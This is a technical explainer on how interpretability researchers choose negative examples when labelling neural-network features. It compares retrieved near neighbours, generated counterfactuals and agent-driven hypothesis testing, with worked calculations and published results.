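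Decoder similarity compares what two features contribute to the rebuilt vector, which is related to when they fire but isn't the same thing. It also can't find neighbours for a single probe, which has no dictionary of other features to compare it with. Even with an SAE, the neighbours depend on the training run. In five of the models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, only 47% to 63% of the features in one SAE had a close match in another that differed only in its random starting point. Two researchers who train SAEs on the same model may therefore give the same feature different negatives.

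### Near negatives that contain the concept

The most serious objection to retrieval is that it also finds mislabelled negatives. In the earlier invented example, one random negative in 5,000 contained the concept but was labelled negative because the feature had missed it. These missed excerpts resemble the positives, so retrieval tends to select them. If they all fall within the closest 1% of the corpus, one candidate in 50 is mislabelled, and a prompt with five negatives has a 10% chance of including one. If they all fall within the closest 0.1%, one in five is mislabelled and the chance rises to 67%. Narrowing the search eventually does more harm than good, because the wider set already contained most of the useful negatives that are easily confused with the positives.

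The recipes differ in how they try to keep the concept out.

| Recipe | Where it measures nearness | Condition on the target feature |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Sentence embeddings | Inactive |
| Bouanani and colleagues | CLIP embeddings | Below its average |
| FALCON | The network's other features | Below its average |
| Meissen and colleagues | Representations or concept activations, after steering | None in the formulas |
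| EleutherAI's 2024 test | Decoder vectors | None |

Requiring the target feature's activation to be below a threshold removes inputs on which the feature is clearly active, but inputs just below the threshold can still contain a faint or partly hidden version of the concept. A researcher can exclude these too. If the threshold is the feature's average activation, how well it works depends on the feature. An SAE feature that is zero on 99.9% of inputs has an average barely above zero, so "below average" is almost the same as "inactive". A neuron that is moderately active on most images has a much higher average, and images below it may still show the concept.

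Work on a related problem suggests that such negatives worsen results. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for a given task. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. The method trains a small SAE on the heads' outputs and looks for codes that appear in the positive examples, which require the task, but never in the negatives, which should not trigger it. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1807 to 18" with a later year.

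O'Neill and Bui compared several kinds of negative for this task. The best ones gave an impossible end date, such as a competition that lasted "from the year 1523 to the year 14". Another set used start years ending in 01, as in "from the year 1501 to the year 15". The method recovered the known heads less well with this set. The model probably still looks for a larger number in these prompts, so the heads are still active in the supposed negatives.

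A margin doesn't help with feature absorption, in which an SAE feature is completely inactive on inputs that plainly contain its concept. SAE training rewards activating few features. Suppose one feature represents US cities and another represents New York. Every mention of New York is also a mention of a US city, so the SAE can store both facts in the New York feature's decoder vector and leave the city feature at zero. Sentences about New York then meet any threshold for inactivity and become negatives for "US cities".

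Retrieval is likely to find these sentences. A sentence-embedding search finds them because texts about New York resemble texts about Chicago. A decoder search finds them because the New York feature has absorbed part of the city direction. If c and n are orthogonal unit vectors for "US city" and "New York", and the New York feature's decoder vector is an equal mixture, its cosine similarity with c is

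⟨(n + c)/√2, c⟩ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

This is very high for two vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the search would probably return the New York feature among its first results.

One reply is that an absorbed input is a correct negative. The feature doesn't fire on New York, so "US cities other than New York" predicts its activations better than "US cities" does. Someone who plans to use the feature as a monitor would want to know that it misses New York. The reply is less convincing if the goal is to name the concept the network represents. An explainer given several New York sentences among five negatives may also get the exception wrong and produce something like "Midwestern cities".

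The researcher can look for absorption by projecting a negative's representation onto the feature's decoder vector. A large projection with zero activation suggests that another feature is representing the concept. Any active feature with an overlapping decoder vector also raises the projection, so this test doesn't prove absorption, but it narrows the negatives to a small number for the researcher to read.

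### Neighbours that differ in other ways

A near neighbour is still a different text or photograph. The closest beardless face to a bearded one may also have different glasses, lighting and expression, and an explainer that compares the two cannot tell which difference matters. The problem is worse in small or specialised collections, where even the nearest neighbour may differ a lot from the activating example. Bouanani and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

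Showing several pairs reduces the problem if the irrelevant differences vary from pair to pair. Suppose a positive and its neighbour could differ in 20 irrelevant properties, each with a probability of 30%. A single pair almost certainly differs in at least one of them. Across five independent pairs, the beard is sure to differ every time, while the chance that a given irrelevant property does is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and the chance that any of the 20 does is about 5%.

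The calculation fails if the search repeatedly introduces the same irrelevant difference. For a feature that detects beards, a collection might contain few clean-shaven men. The nearest beardless faces would then mostly be women, and the explainer could reasonably answer "men". Bouanani and colleagues report a similar case, in which a feature's positives showed women in varied settings, its near negatives mostly showed men, and the labels described the feature as detecting women. That is probably right, since the settings varied. But the explainer would have received the same images if the feature had responded to something else that the women in the collection shared and the men lacked, such as long hair.

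Random negatives also differ from the activating examples in irrelevant ways, usually many more, but these differences are less consistent because no search selected the negatives. Depending on the collection, five close negatives with a few repeated differences may be more or less informative than five distant negatives with many varied ones. Steer-then-retrieve's results suggest that the distant ones can be more informative.

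### When the description loses the concept's core

A negative can also be so close to the positives that it shares most of the concept, and someone asked how the two differ may then leave out the shared part. FALCON does this by design when it deletes "dog" from the description of a dog breed. "Komondor" still identifies the animal, but the description of a feature for shaggy dogs in general would keep only "shaggy" and "coat", which also fit sheep and rugs. Bouanani and colleagues criticise FALCON for removing words that may be partly relevant even if they also fit the negatives.

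Their own method reduces shared content by degrees. It chooses from a list of candidate labels by comparing vectors. Let p and n be the CLIP vectors of a positive and its near negative, both of length 1. The method computes

p − γ⟨p, n⟩n

where γ is between 0 and 1. It takes a sum of these over all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the label whose CLIP vector is most similar to the result. With γ = 0, the negatives have no effect. With γ = 1, the result for each pair is orthogonal to its negative, so everything that lies along the negative's direction is gone.

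Full subtraction sometimes removes too much. One feature's positives showed elephants, and its near negatives showed other animals in the same habitat. Labelling methods that used only the positives correctly chose "elephant". Subtracting the near negatives removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

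The skin images show the same problem on a larger scale. Across 64 features, the positive and negative sets had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96. For a pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, so little of the original remains to compare with the labels. Half subtraction leaves a length of 0.56. With the dataset's eight diagnoses as candidates, the chosen labels correlated with the features' activations at 12% for full subtraction, 17% for half and 18% for a similar method without negatives. Adding candidate labels that GPT-5.2 wrote after seeing both sets of images raised these correlations to 22%, 25% and 20%, respectively. The standard errors are between two and three points, so the ranking of the methods is suggestive at best. On ordinary photographs, where the pairs were presumably less alike, full or nearly full subtraction worked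 best.

Instructions to an explainer that reads examples can have an effect similar to subtracting vectors. Bouanani and colleagues ask for concepts that are present in all the positives and absent from the negatives. If every negative for the "stop" feature contains "stop", an explainer that follows this literally will answer "don't" or "won't" and omit the word the feature fires on. Asking for a description that fits the positives and excludes the negatives avoids this, because "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" qualifies even though "stop" appears in both the positives and the negatives.

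Adding some random negatives is another possible remedy. Ordinary text contains many phrases such as "don't know" and "won't be", which show that a negation alone doesn't activate the feature. The near negatives already rule out "stop" alone, so the explanation has to mention both the negation and "stop".

O'Neill and Bui tested a similar idea in their search for attention heads. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" with "Sam". The negatives replace the second "Elon" with "Andrej". Heads that detect names do the same thing in both versions, so a method that looks for differences could miss them. O'Neill and Bui therefore expected that adding "easy negatives", random passages from a large text collection, would help the method find them, but it lowered performance. In another task, which involved years, replacing the close negatives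 with unrelated sentences also made the results considerably worse.

These results favour close negatives, but they don't show that mixing in random ones would hurt an explainer. O'Neill and Bui suggest that the easy negatives made their SAE use codes for unrelated text, leaving fewer to distinguish the positives from the close negatives. Their main experiments used only 200 codes. An explainer that reads 20 excerpts doesn't have to divide a fixed set of codes among them, although each random excerpt may take the place of a closer one in the prompt.

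## The case for generated counterfactuals

A search can only return inputs that already exist, so a collection with few clean-shaven men has few good matches for a bearded man. A researcher can instead use an image generator to produce a picture of the same man without his beard.

The case for generated counterfactuals is the same as for a controlled experiment, which changes one factor and holds the others fixed. In the earlier example, each of 20 irrelevant properties had a 30% chance of differing between a positive and its retrieved neighbour. Suppose a generator lowers that chance to 1%. A single pair then has an 82% chance of differing in none of the 20. With two independent pairs, the chance that at least one irrelevant property differs in both is about 0.2%.

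Real matched pairs are scarce in other fields too. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used pairs of traffic scenes that were identical except for one concept. No dataset contained such pairs, so the researchers rendered their own in CARLA, a driving simulator. This method requires knowing what to change between the two scenes, which is what a researcher studying an unlabelled feature is trying to find out.

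### Steering one image in two directions

Meissen and colleagues make image pairs without naming the concept first. They use a generator they call ConceptDecoder, in four steps:

1. They pass a real image, the seed, through the vision model to get its representation, a single vector.
2. They steer this vector along the concept direction twice, with the equation given earlier, once to a high target activation and once to a low one.
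3. They decode both steered vectors into images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits the vector.
4. They repeat this for other seeds and ask the explainer what the high images have that the low images lack.

Both images are synthetic, so the generator's flaws appear in both. If the explainer compared the original photograph with a decoded negative, every flaw would be another difference between them. Details that the vector doesn't specify depend on the starting noise, so both images also need the same noise for those details to match.

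Training the generator takes a lot of compute, about 3.5 days on four A100 data-centre chips, or roughly 336 chip-hours. That is about 40 chip-minutes for each of the 512 SAE features for the face images. But each generator works for only one kind of image and one vision model, so the satellite images need another. For tissue, Meissen and colleagues used PixCell-256, an existing public generator. They suggest that large general-purpose image generators might eventually make the special training unnecessary.

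To measure fidelity, Meissen and colleagues decoded unsteered vectors into images, passed the images back through the vision model and compared the new vectors with the originals. The average cosine similarity was 0.746 on faces and 0.844 on satellite images, where 1 would be a perfect match. A similarity of 0.746 is an angle of about 42 degrees, so the generated face often differs from what the vector specified. The steered vector reaches its target activation exactly, but the image made from it may not. A researcher can run both images through the vision model again and discard pairs that miss their targets, but Meissen and colleagues do not describe such a filter.

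ConceptDecoder's pairs work well for items a person can take off, such as glasses and hats. With them, the explainer labelled two features "Eyeglasses" and "Wide-brimmed hats", both with an F1 of 0.98. For another feature it wrote "Neutral or Negative Facial Expressions", which scored 0.45, worse than guessing. On average, the pairs did better than random negatives on faces but worse than them on tissue and satellite images.

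### Images that flip a classifier's decision

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses counterfactual pairs to explain whole image classifiers. An algorithm looks for a small, meaningful change to an image that flips the classifier's decision, without being told what to change. A vision-language model describes how the original and altered images differ. A language model then uses the descriptions of many pairs to propose general rules, such as "class 1 contains a red object".

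The next step tests these rules. An image editor adds the rule's concept to new images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The rule's score is the average effect on the classifier's output, which is 0 or 1:

effect = | average of (output with the concept − output without it) |

A score near 1 means the concept alone controls the decision. If no single rule scores well, the researchers combine rules and test the combinations.

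Zablocki and colleagues tested this on 12 classifiers of simple rendered scenes, covering six hidden rules and two network designs. The method ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. The exception was a classifier for red metal objects, for which it proposed "red object", with an effect of 43%, and "metal object", with 12%. The combination "red metal object" then reached 62%. When they captioned each image separately instead of describing the difference within each pair, the method succeeded for only 4 of the 12 classifiers, so much of the benefit came from comparing matched images directly.

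Driving scenes were harder. The classifier predicted whether a car could turn right, and its training data was deliberately biased so that a vehicle on the left always meant it could not. GIFT found "dense traffic in left lane", with an effect of 45%, but "dense traffic" scored slightly higher at 51%. GIFT needed about 20 pairs, compared with three for the simple scenes, because a flipped driving scene usually changes in several ways at once. In an earlier user study, people inspected counterfactual images of this kind without GIFT's later steps, and 35% of them missed the bias.

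The same procedure should work for a feature if the researcher replaces the classifier's decision with whether the feature is active. The test would still assume that the image editor leaves other concepts mostly unchanged, a weakness that Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rewriting a text and running it again

For text, a researcher can ask a language model to remove one property from an activating excerpt while changing as little else as possible. The edited text has no stored activation, so the researcher runs it through the subject model (the one that contains the feature) and records the new value. If the feature stops firing, the edited text is a closely matched negative for the original excerpt. If it still fires, the researcher learns that the feature doesn't depend on what the edit removed.

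The feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" is a clear example. The sentences are invented, and the last column is inferred from that description of the feature.

| Text | Edit | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| "They won't stop the bus for lunch" | None | Active |
| "They will stop the bus for lunch" | Negation removed | Inactive |
| "They won't clean the bus for lunch" | Verb replaced | Inactive |

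The first edit changes one word. The edited sentence doesn't activate the feature even though it still contains "stop", buses and lunch, so those aren't enough to activate it. "Won't" alone could still explain the difference, but the second edit rules that out. Together, the three sentences give an explainer good evidence for mentioning both the negation and the verb.

Editing a text to remove what activates a feature requires a guess about what to remove. EleutherAI proposed two kinds of edit that need less guesswork: swapping the activating words for synonyms that don't activate the feature, and letting a language model fill in new words around them. Another option, which doesn't require this guess, is to steer the feature while a language model writes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) does this with SAE features and calls the results "quasi-counterfactual"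 texts. They are not exact counterfactuals because each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so once the steered text departs from the unsteered one, the two can differ in ways unrelated to the feature.

### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

To find SAE features that represent reasoning, several research groups have looked for features that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. This method uses random negatives and has their usual weakness. Phrases such as "first, I need to" are common in worked solutions and rare elsewhere, so a feature that detects such a phrase looks like one that detects reasoning.

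*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests for this in six open models: two each from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, Llama 3.1 8B, and a Llama model that DeepSeek adapted for reasoning. The researchers took 64-token excerpts from two collections of worked solutions and from a large collection of general text. For each combination of model, layer and solution collection, they kept up to 100 features whose activation differed most between the solutions and the general text.

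Their first test was token injection. They inserted a few of a feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text, for example by putting three of them at the front. They measured the effect with Cohen's d:

d = (average activation with the tokens − average without them) / standard deviation

In the 14 main combinations, which cover the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the tokens alone. This counts any significant effect with d of at least 0.2, which is small. With a stricter cut-off of 0.8, the range is 23% to 66%. In the Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of the features passed the stricter cut-off, and roughly half didn't respond at all.

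A feature that ignores isolated tokens might still respond to a style of writing. The researchers therefore took up to 20 of the remaining features from each combination and gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's most activating tokens and some activating excerpts. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that fits the hypothesis but contains no reasoning, and paraphrases of activating excerpts that keep the reasoning but change the wording.

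In each round, Gemini wrote five texts without reasoning and five paraphrases, and the researchers ran them all through the subject model. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation was above 50% of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning excerpts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. Gemini continued for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

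It rejected all 248 features from the main combinations, 236 of them with high confidence, and all 117 features from the other three models. One feature had fired on passages that break a calculation into parts, but it fired just as readily on "To iron the dress shirts correctly, I need to press the collars separately".

Not all of these pairs isolate what the feature responds to. One activating passage begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away. Gemini's paraphrase begins "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic" and does the same subtraction. The feature fires on the first and not on the second, so doing the sum is not enough to activate it. But the paraphrase dropped the first person, the word "initially", the phrase "need to" and the step-by-step narration. Any one of these four changes,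 or any combination of them, could be responsible:

2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible explanations

Gemini's description of this feature mentions adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". The excerpt printed in the paper contains neither, so the pair doesn't support that part of the description. A closer edit would change only the first person to the third, giving "Initially, she needs to examine the provided numbers". Testing every combination of changes would take 14 more texts.

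The study is strong evidence that a comparison with ordinary text is a poor way to find reasoning features. It is weaker evidence of how inaccurate each label was. Three successes in up to 50 attempts prove that exceptions exist, but nearly any short description of a feature probably has some. Running the same procedure on features with a simple, well-established meaning would show how often it rejects a correct label. According to the paper, reasoning could still be spread over many features, or mixed with cues inside one.

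### Whether models can write near misses

EleutherAI wrote in 2024 that models "aren't great at consistently generating negations" or texts that almost contain a concept. This was an impression, given in a list of ideas it had not tried. It had run a related test, asking a model to write ten texts that fit a description and checking whether they activated the feature. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the texts didn't activate it, though this may have been because the descriptions were inaccurate.

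In the reasoning study, a newer model, Gemini, did well at a task that was easier because the texts did not have to be near misses. The false positives could be about anything, and the paraphrases could change every word. Gemini finished within two rounds for 75% of the 153 features whose round counts the paper reports, and only three features reached the ten-round limit.

An unreliable generating model is a smaller problem when the researcher can check its output. If it succeeds in 30% of its attempts, five attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one usable text. But running the studied model on the edited text only confirms that the target feature stopped activating. To find out whether the edit changed anything else, the researcher has to compare the other features before and after, or at least count the changed words.

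### When other attributes change too

Steering also changes any concept whose direction overlaps with the target's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as a reason it can be hard to remove a single capability or cue from a model without changing the rest of its behaviour. A doctoral thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), notes that editing a single concept often requires representations that keep concepts separate.

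*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows that steering can have large side effects. The researchers steered SAE features in a model that writes radiology reports, and a language model scored the intended and unintended changes. Unintended changes were more common overall. A few reflected real medical associations, such as a steered report mentioning collapsed lung tissue along with fluid around the lungs, but most did not. The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because some original reports were so vague that any detail in the steered version counted as an unintended change.

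Using several seeds doesn't solve this, because the overlap is the same in every pair. If "beard" overlaps with "hat", both change in every pair the explainer receives.

A researcher who knows which direction w is causing the trouble can remove it from the steering direction v:

v′ = v − w⟨v, w⟩ / ‖w‖²

Moving along v′ leaves the projection onto w unchanged. In the earlier example, with v = (2, 1) and z = (3, 1), steering to an activation of 2 lowered the projection onto w = (1, 0) from 3 to 1. The corrected direction v′ is (0, 1), and reaching an activation of 2 along it requires moving z to (3, −4). This keeps the projection onto w at 3, but moves z a distance of 5 instead of 2.2. The more v and w overlap, the further z must move, and the less likely the result is to resemble the representation of any real image.

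Other generators control the side effects differently. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the generator a list of named concepts, such as "smile", and switches one while leaving the rest unchanged, so it only works for concepts on the list. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) makes two versions of a chest X-ray's representation, one with a concept vector added and one with it subtracted, then decodes both and takes the difference between the images pixel by pixel. Comparing the images in a "beard" pair this way would show whether the hat had also changed.

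### Unnatural inputs

A generated input can also be unlike anything the feature normally encounters. The steered vector may lie where no real image's vector does, so the generator has to produce a kind of image it never saw in training. Generated text can be unnatural too. One of Gemini's counterexamples in the reasoning study describes someone who "first comprehensively stocked the break room". Few people write like that, so the feature's response to it may be weak evidence of how the feature responds to ordinary text.

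Running the input through the model again partly answers this objection. Even if a sentence is strange, the model's activation on it is real, so a description that predicts it wrongly is wrong about that sentence. The description may still be right about nearly everything people write. Whether that is good enough depends on what the description is used for, as with rare confusions.

If the explainer's prompt contains real positives and generated negatives, the explainer may describe the difference between real and generated inputs. ConceptDecoder avoids this by generating both. With text, a researcher can have the model that writes the negatives rewrite the positives too, telling it to keep the concept, and then run the rewrites through the subject model to check that the feature still fires. Any quirks of the writing model's style then appear in both the positives and the negatives.

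### Concepts with no clear opposite

Removing a pair of glasses from a face leaves a face without glasses, but it is less obvious what should replace the open water in a satellite image. Meissen and colleagues raise this example, along with "dense cellular architecture" in tissue. Forest, farmland or a town could replace the water, and each would suggest a different description. Replacing a lake with a forest also changes the colour, the texture and most of the other content, so very little stays the same across the pair.

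They give this as the reason ConceptDecoder lost to random negatives on the tissue and satellite images. The satellite generator reproduced its vectors more closely than the face generator did, which somewhat favours their explanation over another possible one, that the generator was bad. However, satellite images may resemble one another more than faces do, which would also make the vectors more similar. On another common measure, which compares generated images with real ones as a group, the satellite images scored worse than the faces.

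Text has similar cases. Translating a French sentence to remove "written in French" changes every word, and removing punctuation leaves a text that hardly anyone would write. A researcher can choose the alternative explicitly, for example by asking what separates water from bare soil. The answer is then well defined, but it may omit whatever water and bare soil have in common. For a concept that fills the whole input, a varied set of random negatives is probably better, because it includes many of the alternatives.

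### What the decoder produces and what the encoder detects

With SAE features, Meissen and colleagues select images with the encoder but steer with the decoder, so a steered negative may still activate the feature. Suppose a feature has the decoder vector (1, 0), the encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and an encoder offset of −0.5. For z = (2, 1), the decoder projection is 2 and the encoder's output is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5

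Steering the decoder projection down to 0 gives (0, 1). The encoder's output is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the feature is still active on the supposed negative. Switching it off requires steering the projection to −0.5 or lower.

The mismatch can also mislead the explainer when the feature does switch off. The image pairs show what changes when the representation moves along the decoder vector, but the judge's test is about which inputs activate the encoder. If a feature detects glasses but its decoder vector also contributes to "formal clothing", the edited images may lose neckties as well as glasses. Linear probes don't have this problem, since the same vector detects the concept and steers it. In vision research, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes how to learn two directions for each concept, one for detecting it and one for adding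 or removing it.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) edited 147 SAE features related to whether a noun takes a singular or plural verb, once through the decoder and once under a constraint from the encoder. The two edits had clearly different effects when the researchers added the features' target values to another sentence, but when they removed the features, the difference was close to zero and within the margin of error. Negatives are made by removing a feature, so decoder steering may be safer for generating the low-activation example in a pair than the high-activation one. However, this result comes from one grammatical task, and researchers can avoid relying on it by running each generated input through the encoder before using it.

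## The case for choosing negatives to test a draft description

Random sampling, nearest-neighbour search and editing can all produce negatives before anyone has written a description. Some researchers think it is wrong to choose negatives without a draft description, because a negative only helps if it contradicts something the explainer would otherwise write. For example, "The next stop is the central library" helps correct the draft "the word 'stop'", but not the draft "'stop' after 'don't'", which already excludes it.

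These researchers choose examples in a loop:

1. The explainer drafts a description from activating examples and lists rivals that fit the same examples.
2. It finds or writes inputs on which the draft and a rival predict different results.
3. The subject model processes these inputs, and the researcher records the feature's activation.
4. The explainer revises the draft, and the loop starts again.

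Bayes' rule gives the value of a test input:

odds of draft over rival, after = odds before × P(result | draft) / P(result | rival)

Suppose the draft is "the word 'stop'", the rival is "'stop' after a negative contraction", and each starts with a probability of 50%. Under the draft, the feature has a 90% chance of firing on the library sentence. Under the rival, it has a 5% chance. If the feature stays silent, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, and the draft's probability falls to about 10%. On a random excerpt about tax law, the feature has a 1% chance of firing under either description. The ratio is 1 whether or not it fires, so the explainer learns nothing about which description is right.

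### One feature through two rounds

Suppose the first activating examples for the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" all happen to contain "don't stop". The texts are invented, and the results follow from the feature's behaviour as described here.

| Round | Draft | Test text | Draft predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "stop" | "the next stop is the central library" | Active | Inactive |
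| 1 | "stop" | "they stop for lunch at noon" | Active | Inactive |
| 2 | "stop" after "don't" | "they will stop the bus" | Inactive | Inactive |
| 2 | "stop" after "don't" | "it just won't stop raining" | Inactive | Active |

The first round shows that the draft is too broad, so the explainer adds "after 'don't'". The second shows that the new draft is too narrow, because "it just won't stop raining" was meant as a negative but activates the feature. A search that keeps only inactive texts would have discarded this example.

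Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, report a similar case with a real feature. SAGE is an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and runs tools. It starts with four descriptions based on the ten excerpts that activate the feature most strongly, writes texts that should activate the feature if a description is right, and uses the activations to accept, reject or revise each description. Neuronpedia described one feature of Qwen3-4b, a small open model, as detecting negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got zero activation on both, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". Another feature activated on locks in program code, and SAGE confirmed that it did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door."

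Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They had a language model write new sentences from each description and counted how many reached half the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, 59% did with SAGE and 30% with Neuronpedia's method. The correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text improved less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The sentence-writing test closely resembles the one SAGE runs during its loop, and it doesn't penalise a description for being too narrow. A description that covers only "can't" would score 100% even if the feature also fired on "couldn't".

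### From GPT-4's counterexamples to image experiments

Bills and colleagues tried an early version of this loop in 2023. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a description, measured the neuron's activation on them and had GPT-4 revise the description. This raised the scores, though most of the project's descriptions still scored poorly.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to images with an agent called MAIA. In MAIA, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote its own experiments as short programs. It could fetch the 15 images that activated a neuron most, generate new images from text and edit existing ones. For example, it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child to see whether the wearer affected the neuron's activation.

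On 300 neurons from three vision models, MAIA's labels predicted activations better than those of MILAN, the captioning method also compared with FALCON. MAIA's labels were often about as good as those of human experts with the same tools. Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. For these neurons, human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to an expert's 53% of the time.

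MAIA's labels were less accurate when it couldn't generate images, which suggests that the experiments helped. They were also less accurate without the real activating images, so generated tests worked best as an addition to real examples. The image editor sometimes failed to remove an object or changed too much else. It handled replacements better than removals, so Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie.

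### Competing descriptions with matched controls

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a loop in which an agent maintains several competing descriptions of a language model feature. They tested it mainly on SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 models. For each description, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, then measures the feature's activation on all 24.

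The agent ranks the descriptions on each of seven metrics and averages the ranks. Four of the metrics rely on a language model's judgement: detection, fuzzing, a rating of how well individual examples fit the description, and an overall rating. A fifth uses sentence embeddings to check whether the description is closer to the activating examples than to the controls. The last two are a p-value and Cohen's d for the difference in activation between the two groups. The agent uses the weakest results to guide the next revision. A poor detection score, for instance, is a sign that the description is too broad. The loop can stop early once the ranking has settled and new controls reveal no further false positives.

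The loop corrected one Gemma feature's one-shot description, "Expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that informal French was the main trigger. Prompts based on the best revised description separated from their controls with a d of 2.53, compared with 0 for the original. The original description had a detection F1 of 0.89, so detection alone would hardly have revealed the error.

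Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the overall gain by running up to four rounds of revision on each feature and recording which description ranked first. The same model wrote both the one-shot description and the revisions. The figures for GPT-4o mini and Gemini are averages over two layers.

| Explainer | Features | One-shot description ranked first | A revised description ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
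| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot description, but these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Each feature had a one-shot description and up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Revisions ranked first about that often with Gemini and Claude, but much less often with GPT-4o mini, where the one-shot description ranked first more often than the revision from any single round.

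The revisions of a feature's description often resemble one another, so their scores probably rise and fall together. The one-shot description would then be more likely to score highest by chance, with a probability of up to 50% if the revisions were identical. Gemini's and Claude's results could therefore reflect a real improvement. Comparing the one-shot description directly with the final revision would give a result that is easier to interpret.

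The scores are also noisy. Two nearly identical revisions for the French feature, both describing informal French syntax and colloquial language about technology, had d values of 1.39 and −0.72. The negative value means that the second revision's controls activated the feature more than its supposed positives did. Since d depends only on the activations, the two revisions must have had different test prompts. Using the same prompts for every description would remove this source of variation.

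Averaging ranks also discards information. For a feature the agent flagged as having several unrelated meanings, "Coding snippets and equations" had a d of 13.07 and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" had 0.99. Both had a perfect detection F1 on a test with five examples of each kind, and their average ranks were close (2.29 and 2.57). The coding description's advantage is much larger in the activations than in the average ranks.

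*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct before-and-after comparison. Its agent, DAFI, writes prompts that should activate the feature and "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the share of positives that activate the feature and the share of boundary prompts that don't. When too many boundary prompts activate the feature, DAFI adds exclusions to the description and writes harder boundary prompts. On 100 Gemma features, revision raised the score from 82.1% to 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. But DAFI revises until its scores pass set thresholds and keeps its best round, so some of the gain may come from selecting on the reported measure.

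### An agent that matched the one-shot method

The most discouraging result for hypothesis testing comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents 2*. They first checked Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 SAE by hand, against criteria such as clear scope and coverage of most activations. Nineteen descriptions, or 38%, failed:

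- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the model's next word.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for what 14 could cover.
- Two were wrong. One said "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

Better negatives could plausibly fix the seven descriptions with the wrong scope and the two that were simply wrong, or nine of the 19. Better negatives are unlikely to help with features that are mainly about the next word, because they only show which inputs leave a feature inactive.

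Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could write positives, negatives, matched pairs and texts intended as counterexamples to its current description. For a feature that seemed to detect the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The feature stayed inactive, and the agent concluded that the feature detects recorded evidence. The agent also corrected a description that linked a feature to the word "on", when the feature actually responds to nouns about television.

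These successes did not raise the average score. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent on 27 features with Delphi and human interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and steer the model. The embedding score measures whether a description is closer in an embedding space to texts that activate the feature than to other texts.

| Measure | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
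| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Average of the three | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Features won | 13 | 13 | 1 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how well a description can score. If a feature has several meanings, or another feature has absorbed part of its concept, no short description will predict it well. Their breakdown offers some support. The best method's score averaged 91.6% for features with one dominant token and 76.7% for those with the most scattered activations, though each group had only five features.

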